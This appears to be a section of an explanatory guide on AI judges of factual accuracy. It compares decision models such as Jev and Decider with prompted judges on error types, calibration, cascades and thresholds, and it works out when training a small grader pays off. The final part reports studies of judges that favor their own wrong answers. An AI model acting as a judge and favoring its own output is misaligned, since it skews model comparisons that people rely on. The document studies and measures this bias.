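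Godbole and Jia assume that the human labels are accurate, which the later corrections put in doubt. But wrong labels can't explain the low overlap, because calculating it doesn't involve the labels. Ambiguous claims probably explain some of it. Seo and colleagues found that o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of the best judges, agreed on 69.2% of the ambiguous claims in GrayFacts and 85.3% of the clearer claims in ClearFacts.

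Such differences matter when someone uses a judge to measure how often a model makes mistakes. On a set of summaries of media interviews, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by up to 12.9 points, while the two smaller MiniCheck models overestimated it. For whole summaries, which count as wrong if they contain any unsupported claim, GPT-4 Turbo's error reached 29.8 points.

The judges were somewhat better at comparing models. When the human labels showed that one model was significantly more accurate than another, none of the judges significantly favored the wrong one. They usually erred by finding a difference where the labels showed none, or by missing a real one. GPT-4 Turbo made one of these errors on 26% of pairs and MiniCheck 7B on 20%.

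Godbole and Jia recommend testing a judge on human-labeled examples from the texts it will grade. These examples can also improve the judge's estimates of models' error rates. On one set of answers to questions, MiniCheck 7B's estimates were off by 14.4 points on average. The researchers then used labeled answers from one model to set a threshold that made the estimated error rate match the true one. With this threshold, the estimates for the other models were off by 3.4 points on average. When the researchers instead chose the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy, the estimates were off by 20.2 points on average.

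## How do decision models, which return only label probabilities, compare?

Decision models follow new instructions, as prompted judges do, but they return only label probabilities and cost very little to run, much like fine-tuned graders. In an October 2026 test, the best decision model matched a general-purpose prompted judge at checking answers against a source, at less than 1% of the price, although the two made nearly opposite mistakes.

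### One request and one response

Here is the Millbrook Bridge example again, this time as a request to a decision model. The layout is the one that Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, used for their own tests:

```
{
  "questions": {
    "verdict": {
      "type": "choice",
      "instructions": "Decide whether the document supports the claim.",
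      "criteria": {
        "SUPPORTED": "The document states or clearly implies every part.",
        "UNSUPPORTED": "The document contradicts or omits at least one part."
      }
    }
  },
  "state": {
    "document": "Millbrook Bridge reopened on May 4 after nine weeks of repairs to flood damage.",
    "claim": "Millbrook Bridge closed in early March after a truck hit it."
  }
}
```

The question defines the labels, and the "state" holds the texts to judge. The main part of a response looks like this (the probabilities are invented):

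```
{
  "verdict": {
    "choice": "UNSUPPORTED",
    "probabilities": {"SUPPORTED": 0.08, "UNSUPPORTED": 0.92}
  }
}
```

Software can act on the label probabilities directly, without searching a written reply for the verdict. The model also can't return a label that isn't on the list. Almeida, the founder of TypeSafe AI, says that Jev "can't hallucinate", but that is true only in this sense, because Jev can still give a high probability to the wrong label.

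The idea isn't entirely new, since Min and colleagues also used label probabilities in FActScore, but decision models make this the whole interface.

Jev's responses to multiple-choice questions also include a confidence score, which is easy to mistake for the probability of the chosen label. *Jev 図解ガイド*, an unofficial Japanese guide, reproduces TypeSafe AI's own example, in which Jev assigns a customer's complaint to the technical team with a probability of 0.840 but a confidence of 0.596. A threshold chosen for one of these numbers won't suit the other.

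Developers can ask Jev many questions about the same texts in one request. According to TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to the model, Jev answers each question independently, and adding more barely changes the response time. A developer could therefore split an answer into 30 claims and check them all against a document at once. TypeSafe AI recommends narrow questions like these, which a knowledgeable person could settle in a few seconds. For questions that need extended reasoning, it advises developers to break them into parts and combine the answers in their own code.

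A decision model gives no reasons for its verdicts. The software developer Willison (2026) points out in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* that if Jev marks a message as spam, the user can't tell which part of the message was responsible. A prompted judge's explanation may be inaccurate, but a reader can use it to find the doubtful sentence. A decision model also can't reason in writing before it chooses a label.

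### Jev, Decider and their rivals

Almeida says TypeSafe AI trained Jev with a method called reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. This method trains the model to give probabilities that match how often its answers are right, whereas chatbot training usually rewards replies that people prefer or that software can verify. Jev responds in 0.07 to 0.5 seconds, and its output is free.

In a demonstration, Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) put the same four questions about a support ticket to Jev and to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google. Both gave the same answers, Jev in 0.45 seconds and Gemini in 1.38 seconds.

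Imitations appeared within a week of Jev's launch on September 14, 2026. Willison mentions one called Kev, which is built on the open model Qwen 3.5 and comes in three versions with 0.8, 4 and 9 billion parameters. Fine-tuned graders are usually in the same size range.

Perplexity, an AI search company, made its Decider by fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B, an open general-purpose model, and published the resulting weights. It also sells access to Decider at $0.02 per million input tokens and to a smaller, 4-billion-parameter version at $0.01, according to EconoTimes' *Perplexity Sets Input Fees for Two Decision Models at $0.01 and $0.02* (2026).

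OpenAI's version is the Decisions API, which uses its GPT-6 Luna model and became generally available on October 22. According to OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026), it is up to ten times as fast as Luna through the company's ordinary interface. The API accepts both images and text. In an example from Willison (2026), *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, it is asked whether a photo of two pelicans contains any mammals and returns a probability of 0.0.

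These are the five decision models that Liu and colleagues tested, with the prices at the time:

| Model | Maker | Parameters | Price per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1.1 | Perplexity | 27 billion | $0.02 |
| d1 | Liquid AI | Not reported | $0.04 |
| Jev 1.13 | TypeSafe AI | Not reported | $0.042 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | Not reported | $0.10 |
| Clef | Cloudflare | 27 billion | $0.24 |

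TypeSafe AI has since released Jev 1.14, which it describes as slightly better at most things. In its announcement, *Jev*, the company also warns that Jev is less reliable on long inputs, which could be a problem for checking claims against long documents.

### Five kinds of error

Liu and colleagues compared these models with GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model that costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. They used 9,852 items from six existing datasets. For each item, the judge had to decide whether a text contained one particular kind of error:

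- a false fact, such as a wrong name or date (1,621 items)
- a fabrication, such as a list of great inventions that includes a nonexistent "chromoflare device" (1,616 items)
- a conflict with a source, such as a summary that reports four deaths when the article reports three (2,675 items)
- a contradiction within the text, such as a novel that results from a promise to a dying man and, a few lines later, from a bet between friends (1,646 items)
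- a broken instruction, such as an answer with spaces when the user asked for none (2,294 items)

The false facts and fabrications test truthfulness, because the judges had no source to check them against. The source conflicts test grounded factuality. Self-contradictions and ignored instructions matter less to someone choosing a judge of factuality, because a text can have either flaw without misstating any fact about the world.

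The best decision model appears in the paper as "pplx". Appendix B identifies it as Perplexity's 27-billion-parameter Decider 1.1, and the price that Liu and colleagues used is also Perplexity's. The paper's citation for the model leads to Nimble, a 9-billion-parameter model from Bespoke Labs, but this seems to be a mistake.

The table shows balanced accuracy in percent and the total cost of judging all the items:

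| Judge | False facts | Fabrications | Source conflicts | Contradictions | Instructions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider | 78.9 | 79.9 | 82.7 | 73.3 | 71.1 | $0.21 |
| Jev | 75.0 | 80.7 | 82.5 | 69.0 | 61.8 | $0.54 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.8 | 82.7 | 64.0 | 67.0 | 54.2 | $1.04 |
| Clef | 72.1 | 71.2 | 68.2 | 61.3 | 64.5 | $2.59 |
| d1 | 67.8 | 70.5 | 75.8 | 58.5 | 62.5 | $0.41 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 81.6 | 82.0 | 82.7 | 77.1 | 78.9 | $30.80 |

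Decider ties with GPT-6 Sol on source conflicts and trails it by about 3 points on false facts, 4 on contradictions and 8 on instructions. On fabrications, GPT-6 Luna leads GPT-6 Sol by less than a point.

GPT-6 Sol's results may not be the best a prompted judge can achieve. Liu and colleagues asked it for a verdict and probabilities without an explanation, and it took about two seconds per item, so it probably did little reasoning. Almeida puts the price of general-purpose models at up to $10 per million input tokens, so much more expensive models than GPT-6 Sol could also be tried.

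The scores for false facts and fabrications overstate how well every judge would do in practice. Most of the test items for these errors come from HADTest, a dataset in which GPT-4o planted a single error in each flawed response. The others come from FAVABench, in which people marked errors that ChatGPT and Llama models made on their own. On fabrications, Decider scored 94.8% on HADTest and 63.8% on FAVABench, and GPT-6 Sol scored 92.6% and 68.4%. On false facts, both scored between 65% and 68% on FAVABench. The datasets differ in other ways, so planted errors may not explain the whole gap. Still, none of the six judges scored above 71% on FAVABench for either kind of error, which is a weak result for catching real mistakes without a source.

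The large gap on instructions may partly reflect how Liu and colleagues asked one broad question, whether a response broke any of its instructions. TypeSafe AI's documentation advises developers to split such questions. When a response broke only one instruction, Decider detected the violation 46% of the time and GPT-6 Sol 76% of the time. Asking about each instruction separately might narrow the gap at little extra cost, but the study didn't test this.

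### Equal scores from opposite mistakes

Three judges are within 0.2 points of each other on source conflicts, but they would be useful for quite different purposes. The last column is calculated from the published error rates:

| Judge | Misses | False alarms | Responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider | 31.5% | 3.2% | 26% |
| Jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 37% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 52% |

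Human labelers marked 35% of the responses as conflicting with their source. Using GPT-6 Sol to estimate this rate would give 52%, and using Decider would give 26%. Jev's estimate would be the closest, because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. GPT-6 Sol would be better for removing conflicting responses before users see them, since it misses only 6% of them. Decider would suit someone with little time to review flags, because about 92% of its flags are right, compared with 64% for GPT-6 Sol.

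Some of GPT-6 Sol's false alarms may be real errors that the annotators overlooked. Liu and colleagues used the existing labels without rechecking them, and Nahum and colleagues found many wrong labels in similar datasets.

The tie also depends on which texts are in the dataset. RAGTruth, the only source of these items, contains summaries, answers to questions, and descriptions of structured data such as tables. Decider beat GPT-6 Sol on the descriptions, 86% to 79%, but lost on the summaries, 72% to 82%. The results varied more when Liu and colleagues grouped the responses by the model that wrote them. On responses from Llama 2, Decider scored 85% and GPT-6 Sol 78%. On responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Decider scored 54%, close to guessing, while GPT-6 Sol scored 80%.

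This is probably because Decider misses isolated and subtle errors. It caught 96% of responses in which annotators had marked at least three errors, but only 57% of those with one. GPT-6 Sol caught 91% of the responses with one error. Current models probably make fewer and subtler mistakes than Llama 2 did, so Decider may do worse on their answers than its overall score suggests.

GPT-6 Luna, by contrast, missed only 2% of the source conflicts but flagged 70% of the sound responses, which explains its low score of 64.0%.

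### How far to trust the probabilities

TypeSafe AI advertises Jev's probabilities as calibrated. Liu and colleagues checked the calibration of all the models by comparing each one's average confidence with its accuracy. Jev, Decider, Clef and d1 were mildly overconfident, with average confidence 4 to 12 percentage points above their accuracy. The gap was 18 points for GPT-6 Luna and 16 for GPT-6 Sol. The comparison with GPT-6 Sol isn't quite fair because it had to write down its own estimates, while the decision models return label probabilities directly.

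Among the decision models, the dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the choice of model for only 15%. A developer's calibration figures are therefore a poor guide to how well calibrated the probabilities will be on a new kind of text.

For deciding which verdicts to recheck, it matters more whether a judge is less confident when it is wrong. If one correct verdict and one wrong verdict are picked at random, the correct one has the higher confidence about 73% of the time for Decider and Clef, and 67% of the time for GPT-6 Luna. A rate of 50% would mean that confidence was useless for finding errors. Confidence was least useful for broken instructions, where the decision models averaged 64%.

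The models also made many mistakes with high confidence. GPT-6 Luna was at least 90% confident in 65% of its verdicts, but only 77% of those were right, and they included 47% of its errors. The other decision models made between 10% and 30% of their errors at that level of confidence. Clef had the lowest share, mainly because it was rarely that confident. GPT-6 Sol was at least 90% confident in 88% of its verdicts, which included 69% of its errors, so rechecking only its less confident verdicts would miss most of its mistakes.

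### Getting a second opinion from another decision model

A cascade normally starts with a cheap judge and passes doubtful cases to a stronger one. Li and colleagues did this with Jev, as did Rao and Callison-Burch in a separate study. Liu and colleagues instead used only decision models, starting with the best one for each kind of error. They sent its least confident verdicts to the second-best model, whose own doubtful cases could go to the third.

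For source conflicts, the best version of this cascade had Decider judge every response and pass the 20% it was least confident about to Jev, which raised balanced accuracy from 82.7% to 84.6%. It also rose from 78.9% to 82.2% on false facts and from 82.7% to 84.6% on fabrications. All three results are slightly better than GPT-6 Sol's, at 1% to 4% of the cost.

These figures are a little optimistic, because Liu and colleagues tried 36 combinations of settings and reported the accuracy of the best one on the same items they used to choose it. When they chose the settings on four-fifths of the items and measured accuracy on the rest, accuracy fell by at most half a point, and the cascades still beat the best single decision model on all three kinds of factual error. But the cascades' remaining lead over GPT-6 Sol (0.1 to 2.3 points) was no longer statistically significant.

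The cascade didn't help with contradictions, where the best setting used Decider alone. With instructions, the cascade added 0.7 points but remained 7 points behind GPT-6 Sol. A majority vote among three decision models was less accurate than the cascade on every kind of error, because two weaker models could outvote the best one.

### Choosing a threshold

All these results use the default threshold of 0.5, which isn't always the best choice. In an example from *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026), a model scores every faulty item 0.40 and every sound one 0.10. A threshold of 0.30 separates them perfectly, but the default catches none of the faulty items.

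If the probabilities were perfectly calibrated, a user could calculate the right threshold from the harm that each mistake does. Let $p$ be the probability of an error, $c_m$ the cost of a miss and $c_f$ the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is worthwhile when the expected cost of staying silent, $p\,c_m$, is greater than the expected cost of flagging, $(1-p)\,c_f$, which means when

$$p > \frac{c_f}{c_f + c_m}$$

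If both mistakes are equally costly, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is four times as costly, it falls to 0.2.

Balanced accuracy calls for a different threshold because it gives misses more weight when errors are rare. For a perfectly calibrated judge, the best threshold is the share of items that contain an error, which is 0.35 for the source conflicts and about 0.10 for the false facts in HADTest. The default threshold probably lowered the scores of cautious judges like Decider, which missed 41% of the false facts in HADTest but raised false alarms on only 6% of the sound responses. GPT-6 Sol would gain less from a new threshold. At least 90% confidence accompanied 88% of its verdicts, so moving the threshold anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9 could change at most 12% of them.

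This may also explain part of the cascade's success on source conflicts. Jev flags more responses than Decider, so sending Decider's doubtful cases to Jev has a similar effect to lowering Decider's threshold. Comparing the cascade with Decider alone at a tuned threshold would show how much Jev adds.

In practice, the probabilities aren't calibrated well enough to rely on the formula, so Husain and Saha recommend tuning the threshold on labeled examples:

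1. Run the model once on the examples and save its scores.
2. Divide the examples into five parts with similar shares of errors.
3. Using four parts, find the threshold with the highest F1. If the application needs a minimum precision or recall, consider only thresholds that meet it.
4. Measure precision, recall and F1 on the remaining part.
5. Repeat until each part has been the test set once, and compare the results with those at 0.5.

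Trying a new threshold only means comparing the saved scores with a different number, so tuning requires no further calls to the model.

Husain and Saha did this with 100 logs from an AI agent that handles apartment rentals. The models had to find failures such as a booking that didn't go through, which is a different task from checking facts. Husain and Saha wanted at least 80% precision and 80% recall. Three of the six models could reach both at some threshold: Decider, OpenAI's Decisions API and d1-ultra, another version of Liquid AI's model. Tuning improved these three less than it improved d1 and Clef Flash, which fell short of the minimums.

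OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna separated failures from successes best, although it had the lowest score on source conflicts in the study by Liu and colleagues. With only 100 logs, the exact thresholds are uncertain, and a user with a different task would need to tune them again. The best threshold also depends on what the verdicts are for. Godbole and Jia found with MiniCheck that a threshold chosen for accuracy can give poor estimates of error rates.

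## When does the lower running cost of a small grader pay for its training?

Decision models have made judging much cheaper than in 2024 for people who don't train their own graders, so a small grader now needs more judgments to recover its training cost. At an assumed training cost of $5,200, it would need about 430,000 judgments if the alternative were GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's most expensive models, and about 200 million if the alternative were Jev.

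### Fixed and recurring costs

Most of the cost of a small grader comes before its first useful judgment, from labels and computing time for training. Any later retraining on new labels adds to this cost. Once trained, the grader needs only a little computing time for each judgment and returns it after a short delay. Nearly all of the cost of a prompted judge is the fee charged for each judgment, and each judgment also involves a delay.

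Labeling is usually the largest fixed cost. *MiniCheck* reports that checking training examples by hand took about 1 minute 40 seconds each. At that speed, one person would need about 390 hours to label its 14,000 synthetic examples, so it makes sense to have GPT-4 label them instead.

Training can be very cheap. According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini costs $5 per million tokens, so one pass through 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would cost $25. But OpenAI has closed this service to new users, and existing customers can use their fine-tuned models only until the company retires the base models. Developers who fine-tune an open model can keep running it for as long as they like.

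The savings from running a small grader have to cover only its extra fixed cost compared with a prompted judge. Both need human-labeled examples for testing, and a prompted judge also needs someone to write and test its instructions. The extra cost is close to zero for someone who downloads a finished grader such as MiniCheck. The calculation below is for people who need to train their own, for example because the available graders do badly on their texts.

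### Where "400 times cheaper" comes from

*MiniCheck* reports that its 770-million-parameter grader scored within a point of GPT-4 and was more than 400 times cheaper to run. Judging the same 13,000 items cost $0.24 with the small grader and $107 with GPT-4, or about $0.018 and $8.23 per 1,000 judgments.

Min and colleagues graded 6,500 short biographies automatically. At 130 to 205 checks per biography, grading that many would take 845,000 to 1.3 million checks. At the 2024 prices, those checks would cost about $7,000 to $11,000 with GPT-4 and $15 to $25 with MiniCheck.

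The $107 is what OpenAI charged, but the $0.24 is an estimate. The developers used their own graphics card (GPU) and multiplied the running time by $0.80 an hour, the price of renting a similar one. The estimate implies a running time of 18 minutes, or about 12 judgments per second, and assumes that the user pays for no idle time.

The ratio also depends heavily on which models are compared. GPT-3.5 cost $4.75 for the same items, only 20 times as much as MiniCheck, but was about five points less accurate. An 11-billion-parameter grader trained on entailment data cost $7.39, more than GPT-3.5. MiniCheck's low cost therefore comes from its small size, and training makes a model that small accurate enough to use.

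### The break-even point

Let $F$ be the extra fixed cost of the small grader, $c_p$ the cost of one judgment by the alternative, and $c_s$ the cost of one judgment by the small grader. After $N$ judgments, the small grader has cost $F + N c_s$ and the alternative $N c_p$. The two are equal when

$$N = \frac{F}{c_p - c_s}$$

The break-even number of judgments is the fixed cost divided by the saving per judgment. If the small grader costs at least as much per judgment as the alternative, it never pays for itself.

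Suppose a developer needs 5,000 labeled examples. At 1 minute 40 seconds each and $36 an hour, the labels cost $5,000. Adding $200 for computing brings the fixed cost to $5,200. The small grader then costs $0.018 per 1,000 judgments, as MiniCheck did. The fees for the alternatives come from Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*:

| Alternative | Fee per 1,000 judgments | Break-even judgments | Equivalent in short biographies |
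|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $12.18 | 430,000 | 2,100 to 3,300 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $0.39 | 14 million | 68,000 to 108,000 |
| Jev | $0.044 | 200 million | 1.0 to 1.5 million |

A company that grades thousands of long answers for every new version of its chatbot could reach the first number quickly, but very few users would reach the last. If the grader needs retraining every year at the same cost, its user has to reach the break-even number every year.

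The example is only illustrative because the small grader's cost and the other fees come from different test sets, though the texts seem to be similar in length. Jev's fee implies about 1,050 input tokens per judgment, and the average document in MiniCheck's benchmark has about 570 words, or roughly 770 tokens, before the claim and instructions. The difference in test sets matters most for Jev, where the saving is only 2.6 cents per 1,000 judgments and a small error in either price would change the answer a lot.

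The formula also leaves out the cost of mistakes, which can be much larger than the cost of computing. Suppose a person checks every flagged claim, at $1 per check. The small grader saves $12.16 per 1,000 judgments compared with GPT-6 Astra, so 12 additional false alarms per 1,000 judgments would cancel almost all of that saving. In the test on authentic peer reviews, the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B raised 249 more false alarms than Claude Opus 4.7, so a user who had to check them all would have been better off with the more expensive judge.

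### Discounts and changing prices

The fee for a prompted judge is also easier to reduce than the table suggests. Many users can wait for their results, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a 50% discount for batch processing, in which a user submits many requests at once and collects the answers later.

New versions of large models can also be cheaper. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, costs $8. Anthropic made the same cut, from $10 for Claude Fable 5.1 to $8 for Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*). If GPT-6.2 Astra used as many tokens per judgment as GPT-6 Astra, 1,000 judgments would cost $4.87 at its half-price rate. The small grader would then need about 1.1 million judgments to break even, instead of 430,000.

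At the low end, OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna. At 1,050 input tokens and 50 output tokens per judgment, 1,000 judgments cost $0.13, and the break-even point is about 46 million judgments. However, Luna did poorly on source conflicts when Liu and colleagues tested it as a decision model. The right price for the formula is that of the cheapest alternative that is accurate enough for the job.

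Caching gives another discount when many prompts begin with the same text. The provider stores the processed text and charges less to reuse it. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and each reuse usually costs a tenth of the normal price.

Suppose a judge must check 30 claims against one 10,000-token report. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, at $2 per million input tokens, sending the report 30 times would cost $0.60. Caching the report on the first request and reusing it for the other 29 would cut this to about $0.08, and Anthropic's 50% batch discount could reduce that to $0.04. These figures leave out the claims and verdicts, which are short. A grader like MiniCheck would have to process all 15 chunks of the report for each claim, but at 12 chunks per second this would still cost less than a cent. With caching and the batch discount,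 Sonnet would cost roughly 5 times as much as the grader, down from roughly 70 times without them.

A user can also put all the claims in one prompt. *MiniCheck* tested this by asking GPT-4 for verdicts on all the sentences of a dialogue summary at once. The cost fell from $16.70 to $6.72, and balanced accuracy changed by less than a point on both datasets. Neither method helps much when each claim has its own document, as it often does when a search engine supplies the evidence.

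Prices can rise too. Willison reported that Google had scheduled the prices of two of its Gemini 4 models to double on December 1, 2026, from $2 to $4 per million input tokens and from $10 to $20 per million output tokens. A break-even calculation therefore depends on an accurate price forecast. Owning a small grader at least protects against sudden changes in one company's fees.

### The cost of an idle GPU

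The $0.018 figure assumes that the GPU is always busy, which is realistic for a large job that runs all at once. At 12 judgments per second, one GPU would make 430,000 judgments in about ten hours and cost $8, after which the user could stop renting it.

A grader that checks a chatbot's answers as they arrive needs a GPU running all the time. At the 2024 price of $0.80 an hour, one GPU costs $19.20 a day, or about $7,000 a year, which is more than the assumed cost of training. If the grader makes only 1,000 judgments a day, each thousand costs $19.20, and even GPT-6 Astra would be cheaper.

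The GPU would have to make about 1,600 judgments a day to match the running cost of GPT-6 Astra, about 49,000 to match GPT-4.1 mini, and about 436,000 to match Jev. These volumes would not recover any of the training cost. The last figure is 42% of the GPU's maximum daily output. Many live services get little traffic at night and on weekends, so a small grader could easily cost more per judgment than Jev.

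Several small graders could share a GPU, or the GPU could do other work in quiet periods. Either would spread the cost, but an engineer would have to set up and maintain the arrangement, and their time is expensive compared with these fees.

### Delay

Delay matters when a person or another program is waiting for the verdict. Li and colleagues measured a median of 0.15 seconds per judgment for Jev, 0.55 for GPT-4.1 mini and 1.89 for GPT-6 Astra. If a program checked one biography's 205 facts and documents one after another, it would take about 31 seconds with Jev and six and a half minutes with GPT-6 Astra.

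A hosted service can usually process many requests at once, so the total delay is closer to that of the slowest request. The slowest 5% of GPT-6 Astra's judgments took at least 3.86 seconds, and with 130 or more requests, at least one would almost certainly be that slow. The slowest 5% of Jev's judgments took at least 0.24 seconds.

A small grader isn't necessarily faster. At 12 judgments per second, one GPU would need 11 to 17 seconds for the same biography. More GPUs would shorten the wait, but each would spend more time idle. Batch discounts don't help users who need quick results, because they only apply to requests that can wait. For several of its models, OpenAI takes 30% off background requests with a two-hour completion window and 40% off those with an eight-hour window.

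### When data can't leave the premises

Hospitals, banks and law firms may have documents that they can't send to an outside company, which makes the price of a hosted judge irrelevant for those documents. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge 10% more for many of their models to keep processing in a particular region. Regional processing may satisfy a rule about which country the data is in, but the text still leaves the organization's computers.

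A small grader can run on those computers, but so can an open general-purpose model or Perplexity's Decider, whose weights are public. An organization that needs privacy therefore has fewer judges to choose from, but it still has to decide whether to train one. The same break-even formula applies, with the larger local model's running cost replacing the fee. The 11-billion-parameter grader in *MiniCheck* needed two GPUs and cost about $0.57 per 1,000 judgments. If a general-purpose model of that size cost the same to run, a $5,200 small grader would break even after about 9 million judgments. It would probably break even sooner against a 30-billion-parameter model, especially if the organization would otherwise have to buy more hardware.

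### One trained model instead of 60 calls

Training can save more when it replaces a whole series of steps. VeriScore is slow because it handles each sentence and claim separately. For a typical answer with 14 sentences and 23 claims, it makes 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 search calls, and 23 model calls to check the claims. These 60 calls take about 100 seconds.

Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFastScore*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to do the extraction and checking in one call:

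1. Software uses each sentence of the answer as a Google query, which takes 14 searches instead of 23.
2. It combines the short snippets from all the results, about 186 of them, into one text of roughly 4,000 tokens.
3. The model reads the answer and the snippets, then writes a list of claims, each labeled "supported" or "unsupported".

Average model time fell from 83.0 to 9.5 seconds, and average search time fell from 21.4 to 13.5 seconds. The paper reports that the new system is 6.6 times as fast overall, but these averages imply only about 4.5 times. The higher figure may be an average of the speedups for individual answers, which are reportedly larger for long answers.

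Searching now takes more than half of the total time, and further training can do little to reduce that. It also cost Rajendhran and colleagues about one cent per answer, at $0.75 per 1,000 searches. The search tools built into OpenAI's and Anthropic's models cost $10 per 1,000 searches, so 14 searches would cost $0.14, far more than a small model's computing time.

VeriScore produced the training labels, so nobody had to label claims by hand. At 100 seconds per answer, it would need about 250 hours to label the training set's roughly 8,900 answers one at a time. The new system would have to grade roughly 11,000 answers to save that much time. Training then took one to two days on four A100 data-center GPUs. This is a small investment for a company that grades answers continuously.

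The faster system is somewhat less reliable. Its scores for individual answers had a correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore's. It gave 66% of VeriScore's claims the same label and 18% a different one, and it missed 15%. One of the researchers checked 401 of its claims by hand and found that about 8.5% of the labels were wrong. Three-quarters of those mistakes were unsupported claims that the system had accepted. Its average scores for 12 language models had a correlation of 0.94 with VeriScore's, so it is better suited to comparing models than to finding the errors in a particular answer.

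Prompting a large model to do the same job in one call worked badly. GPT-4o, given three worked examples, cost about $300 to test and reached a correlation of only 0.33. It found no claims in 29% of the answers. Training was clearly worthwhile compared with prompting GPT-4o, but that model dates from 2024, and a current one might handle the combined task without training.

Rajendhran and colleagues also trained a version that returned only an overall score, to save the time the model takes to write out its list of claims. Its accuracy was 75% on its training data but 45% on the test set, so they abandoned it.

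## What besides factual accuracy sways each kind of judge?

A judge's mistakes distort a comparison between models most when they favor one of the models. Prompted judges tend to favor their own model's answers, longer answers and, in side-by-side comparisons, answers in a particular position. Early studies overestimated the preference for their own model's answers, but some of it remains under careful controls, even on factual questions. Fine-tuned graders avoid several of these biases because of how they work, though they can learn others from the model that wrote their training data.

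### Does a judge favor its own answers?

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to overrate its own output or a related model's. A judge that picks its own answer in 70% of comparisons may have written the better answer in 70% of them, so a test for self-preference needs an independent measure of quality.

The best-known early evidence of self-preference comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarized news articles, then each chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person. The judges favored their own. Bias can be detected here even without human ratings of the summaries. If GPT-4 picks its own summary in 70% of pairs and GPT-3.5 picks its own in 60% of the same pairs, the shares add up to more than 100%, so at least one of them must be wrong some of the time.

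*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared models' judgments with human ones, using conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges tested; an unbiased judge would have no gap.

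That figure may be too high. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 comparisons, so some of the 278 votes against it may have reflected one person's taste, and a good judge could have disagreed. The votes also weren't about factual accuracy. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings and then gave a list, but people preferred GPT-3.5's plain list.

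### Testing judges on their own wrong answers

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used questions with known answers, including multiple-choice knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark. They looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, either the judge's own or another model's. When the strongest judges chose their own answers, those answers were usually correct. But when Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 73% of the time on MMLU.

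A judge's preference for its own wrong answer doesn't prove that authorship mattered, because a model that gets a question wrong often lacks the knowledge to judge other answers to it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore added a control in which they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked the judge to choose again. If the judge chooses its own wrong answer more often than the replacement, the difference is the effect of authorship.

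The table gives the average probability that a judge assigned to the wrong answer. The middle column of figures is calculated from the other two:

| Judge | Questions | Its own wrong answer | Another model's wrong answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU | 53.9% | 51.1% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 |
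| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 38.4% | 26.7% | 11.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | 37.6% | 28.5% | 9.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | TruthfulQA | 28.9% | 16.6% | 12.3 |

Across all the experiments, which also covered math, code, translation and summaries, the control removed an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. On the news articles from the study by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's. More of the effect remained on factual questions, and it grew with model size in the Qwen family.

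These estimates are rough. Qwen2.5-72B got so few MMLU questions wrong that its estimate is based on 50 examples. The TruthfulQA labels came from three other language models voting on which answer was better, so some may be wrong.

The control also misses one way a judge can favor its own model in a ranking. Suppose a model has learned, incorrectly, that ambulances in Japan charge a fee. It will probably write this in an answer and accept it as a judge. It would accept the same mistake from any other model, so the control wouldn't count this as self-preference. But the model makes that mistake more often than the others do, so it still gets an unearned advantage when it is the judge.

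### Current models and yes-or-no verdicts

A judge of factuality usually gives a yes-or-no verdict on one claim at a time, as in the experiments in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026). Those judges decided whether an output met a criterion that software could also check, such as containing no commas. The researchers then divided the rate at which each judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed unrelated models' failures. A judge that wrongly passes 13% of its own failures and 10% of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 1.3.

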